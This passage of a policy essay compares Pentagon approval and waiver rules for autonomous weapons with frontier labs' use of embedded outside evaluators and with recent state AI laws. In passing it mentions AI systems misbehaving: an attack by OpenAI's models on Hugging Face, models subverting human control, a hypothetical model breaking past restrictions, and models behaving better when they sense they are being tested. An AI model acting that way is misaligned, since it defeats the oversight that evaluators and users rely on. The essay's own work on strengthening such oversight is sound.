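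Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that discussion has since moved towards the UN, where the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. The UN includes the countries that stayed out of the Declaration. But a text that all of them could accept would probably require even less testing, and governments would still have to write the procedures themselves.

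## What can civilian frontier labs learn from this?

Governments that endorsed the Political Declaration mostly judge their own military AI. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also judge their own products. In autumn 2026 two of these labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, arranged for outside evaluators to work inside the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Labs can also learn from defence, a less obvious model, because since 2012 the Pentagon has had to decide who approves an autonomous weapon, what happens when the weapon changes and who may grant an exception.

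### Approval before anyone uses the model

Senior Pentagon officials review a weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded. For a lab, development means training, but fielding can begin before public release, because staff may use an unreleased model for months to write code and run experiments. A model that can operate other computers may also do damage while it is still in training.

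Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. Its example is the 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

Directive 3000.09 counts any operational use as fielding, even of a prototype. A lab that adopted this definition would need approval before its engineers used a model for real work. Anthropic already has a similar step, since its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process that comes before the company's own staff use a model. The report also covers Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI is writing safety cases (assurance cases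 about safety) for training, and its new outside assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

The weakness is what happens if a check goes badly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy, that Anthropic's current safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and he has a point, because a threshold written two years before a model exists may measure the wrong thing. But the Pentagon's reviewers also have flexibility, since they have no set pass marks. Their rule limits who can decide to go ahead, and a lab could adopt that limit without fixing its thresholds years in advance.

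### When does an update need a new approval?

The directive leaves open what counts as a substantial change to a weapon. Labs face the same question about their models constantly, because they update them far more often than armies replace munitions.

Anthropic's August report covers models up to July 15, and any model finished later must be covered in the next report or assessed separately. In September, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a summary of its pre-deployment tests of Claude Opus 5.5. METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. METR can sample versions that OpenAI saved at different stages, so it may be able to tell when a bad behaviour first appeared. Its findings will not automatically apply to the next run.

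California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a model. The phrase is vague in the same way as the directive's, so two engineers could disagree in good faith about whether an update qualifies. A lab could avoid this argument by listing in advance the changes that trigger a review, such as a new training method, access to new tools or permission to work unsupervised for longer.

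### Who signs, and who hears about exceptions

Anthropic's 2024 safety policy left the decision to deploy a model to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's leaders decide on its releases, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can order safety measures, including a halt to a release, under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025. This power is the closest counterpart to a Pentagon official's power to refuse to sign, though the committee does not have to approve each model before release.

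The three Pentagon signatories all serve the Secretary, so they are not outsiders. Requiring their signatures creates a record of who accepted the risk and gives each of them a chance to object. A lab could get the same benefit by requiring its heads of research, security and safety to sign, and by publishing their job titles with the decision.

The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive, and labs have no close equivalent. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress should also require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, because it can otherwise continue for years without scrutiny.

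A case at Anthropic shows the use and the limits of such a rule. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Between May 2025 and April 2026 the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 report, about 15 months after the gap began. If someone had approved the gap as an exception, outsiders would have learned of it by June 2025 under a 30-day rule. If nobody had noticed the gap, there would have been no waiver to report, and only a check that the filters were running would have found it, so a lab needs to run such checks as well as report waivers.

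### Evaluators inside the company

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, is independent by law. Frontier labs have given outside evaluators more independence over the past year, but that independence depends on agreements rather than law.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Anthropic had similar power over the October review of its August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but made no redactions. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

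The terms then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The six-person team has company equipment and office space. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

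OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organisations, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions, in the one large training run and can set its own priorities within it.
- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
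- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's role looks least like independent testing. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Transluce published the most detailed terms, and the table compares them with the others' terms.

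| | DOT&E, for a major weapon | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its role | Statute | Agreement with the company | Six-week agreement with the company |
| Who controls the work | The Director approves the test plan | METR, using access that Anthropic grants | Transluce, but OpenAI approves its staff and each request for more access |
| Limits on the report | Congress gets the same text as the Secretary | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
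| Can it stop a release? | No | No | No |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-level". Transluce takes no payment for the work and will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. The safety committee of OpenAI's board, which can halt a release, will receive the full version, including findings that the public cannot see.

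Critics mainly complain that OpenAI has fallen short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. By contrast, the Pentagon's Inspector General has a statutory right to question staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

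Gyges makes a broader objection that also applies to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's later reports are quite critical, which weakens the argument about independence but doesn't address the one about authority. Hegseth cut most of DOT&E's staff without changing its duties, which suggests that legal protection isn't enough either.

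### What the outside reviews found

Anthropic's August report is structured much like an assurance case. It divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and lists the argument's limitations. The Nimrod disaster showed that such an argument needs a reviewer who tries to find its flaws, and METR has done this kind of review three times in 2026.

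In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to correct the public version.

Jurkovic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October about the risk that models would act against human intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

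The third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on November 5. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It gave a different reason, based on what it expected from future models, so the timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

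These reviews are better public evidence of outside scrutiny than anything the Pentagon has released about the senior review, but they too can rest on evidence that readers cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check how METR weighed the evidence.

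### What the state laws require

Three American states have made some of this compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

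Illinois's SB 315 goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse a release | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Anthropic | METR's reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI's leaders or the board's safety committee | Assessors' reports, with redactions |
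| California's SB 53 | The developer | A framework, reports on new models, and incident reports to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | A framework, and incident reports to the state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | From 2028, a check by independent auditors |

None of the state laws requires an official to approve a model before release. The federal government has other powers, such as export controls, but these do not involve routinely reviewing whether a model is safe.

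California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which makes voluntary promises enforceable. But the company writes the framework, so it can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use, and Amodei again defended it as a matter of flexibility. JSP 936 has a similar problem, because British project teams estimate the risk that determines who must approve their work.

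Basumallik and colleagues point out that when Congress ordered the Pentagon to assess its AI models, it was as reluctant as California and New York to set performance thresholds. They also note that Congress might use the fiscal 2027 defence act to override state AI laws, so the Illinois audits could be cancelled before the first one begins.

### One update goes through a Pentagon-style review

Suppose a lab has approved a model that writes software for up to an hour at a time while a person watches. The lab wants to train a new version that works alone for a whole day and can use the internet.

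Before training, the heads of research, security and safety would have to approve a short file. It would state what the new version is for, which systems it may access, how the lab will contain it during training, and what tests it must pass. The lab would then compare the new version with the approved one, as the Army would with its loitering munition. The tasks and the working environment have changed, so the old approval no longer applies.

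The second approval would come before the lab's own engineers used the model. Testers outside the development team would give it 299 day-long tasks that the developers had never seen. Some tasks would include a locked folder that the model has no permission to open. If the model never tried to get around a restriction, the lab could say with 95% confidence that it stays within its restrictions in at least 99% of such tasks.

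A version that tried to break in on 2% of tasks would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing. But a version that did so once in 1,000 tasks would pass about 74% of the time. With a million tasks a day, it would try to get around a restriction about 1,000 times a day.

The tests would also miss a model that behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that Apollo and Anthropic discuss. Reviewers would need records from training and everyday use as well as test results. The labs' pilots are ahead of the Pentagon's rules on this point, because METR and Apollo can examine such records.

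The lab can run the 299 tasks at the same time, so the model would need only a day. Reviewing the records would take longer. At half an hour per record, five reviewers would need roughly four days to get through about 150 hours of reading. To show that the model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 10,000, the lab would need almost 30,000 tasks and about 15,000 hours of reading, which would take one person more than seven years. Another AI model could sort the records first, but somebody would then have to test how much it missed.

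If the whole review took three weeks and the lab updated the model every month, reviewers would be busy for 36 weeks a year and users would get every improvement three weeks late. Some updates also fix security holes, and delaying those updates would be dangerous. The lab could let an urgent fix skip the second approval, as long as it told an outside body within 30 days, gave its reasons and set an end date.

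### Where the comparison breaks down

A lab that rejects its own model loses the revenue and may fall behind a rival, whereas a military buyer can reject a product and let the supplier bear much of the loss. The lab's officials therefore have a stronger reason to approve, which makes outside testers more important for a lab than for the Pentagon. The Pentagon also has some incentive to approve, because the services want the weapons they test and the department has its own reasons to hurry.

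A weapon also has a stated mission, unlike a general-purpose model. The main claim in Kapusta and colleagues' assurance framework holds only within a defined scope, but nobody can list everything that hospitals, banks and students will ask a model to do. Adler and Klaes explain that engineers of industrial machines can hardly foresee and test all the relevant conditions when they do not know where a system will operate.

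Adler and Klaes also offer a partial solution, dividing the argument among the companies involved. A supplier makes claims about its component, the manufacturer about the whole machine, and the company that uses the machine about its own site. A lab could similarly show that its model does not evade monitoring or help to make biological weapons, whatever the task, while a hospital using the model would still have to show that it is accurate enough for its patients. Labs can learn little from defence about making their own part of the argument, because the Pentagon's operational test manual excludes generative AI.

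Secrecy is a third problem. A lab that copied the senior review would be copying a procedure with no public record of success.

### Arguments for and against borrowing

Much of the published debate about embedded evaluators draws on finance. Amodei refers to bank supervisors and Gyges to accountants. Kapusta and colleagues make the best argument for borrowing from defence. They think explicit approval gates can speed up adoption because developers know what they have to show, though they did not measure this benefit. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the Pentagon's assessments may leave out some of the most powerful models because they have a 500-user threshold and exempt systems not yet in operational use. A lab that reviewed only its public models could miss some of its most powerful ones in the same way.

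One argument against outside access is that it creates new risks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. The consequences would be worse if attackers reached a lab's unreleased models through an evaluator, so it is reasonable for labs to supply the evaluator's equipment and screen its staff. It is less clear that security requires labs to decide which of their employees an evaluator may talk to.

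Access alone proves little. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but without a fixed limit it would let the company decide when the public finds out.

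### Which lessons have evidence behind them?

| Lesson for a lab | Basis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on evaluators' access in advance | Evidence | Many vendors in the Pentagon's pilot projects withheld information until the government required it |
| Have outsiders attack the safety argument | Evidence | METR found mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning and survey results |
| Protect the evaluators' staff and funding | Evidence | DOT&E kept its legal duties but had more work than its remaining staff could handle |
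| Require several officials to sign | Design only | No refusal by the Pentagon's senior reviewers is public |
| Review again after a substantial change | Design only | The directive has no measure of "substantial" and no public record of such a review |
| Report waivers within 30 days | Design only | Congress passed the rule in December 2025, and no notice appears to be public |

The evidence for the first three measures is modest. It comes from 11 vendors, a few reviews of one company and one test office, and it shows that the measures help people find problems, but not that they prevent accidents. The other three may work just as well. A lab can do two of them in an afternoon, by adding two signatures to a form and sending a notice, whereas each repeated review would take weeks of skilled work.

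Labs could also publish the kind of evidence that the Pentagon has kept secret, such as how many model versions they reviewed, delayed or refused in a year, and how many exceptions they allowed. They can do this without revealing how they trained any of the models. Illinois's auditors could check those numbers from 2028.
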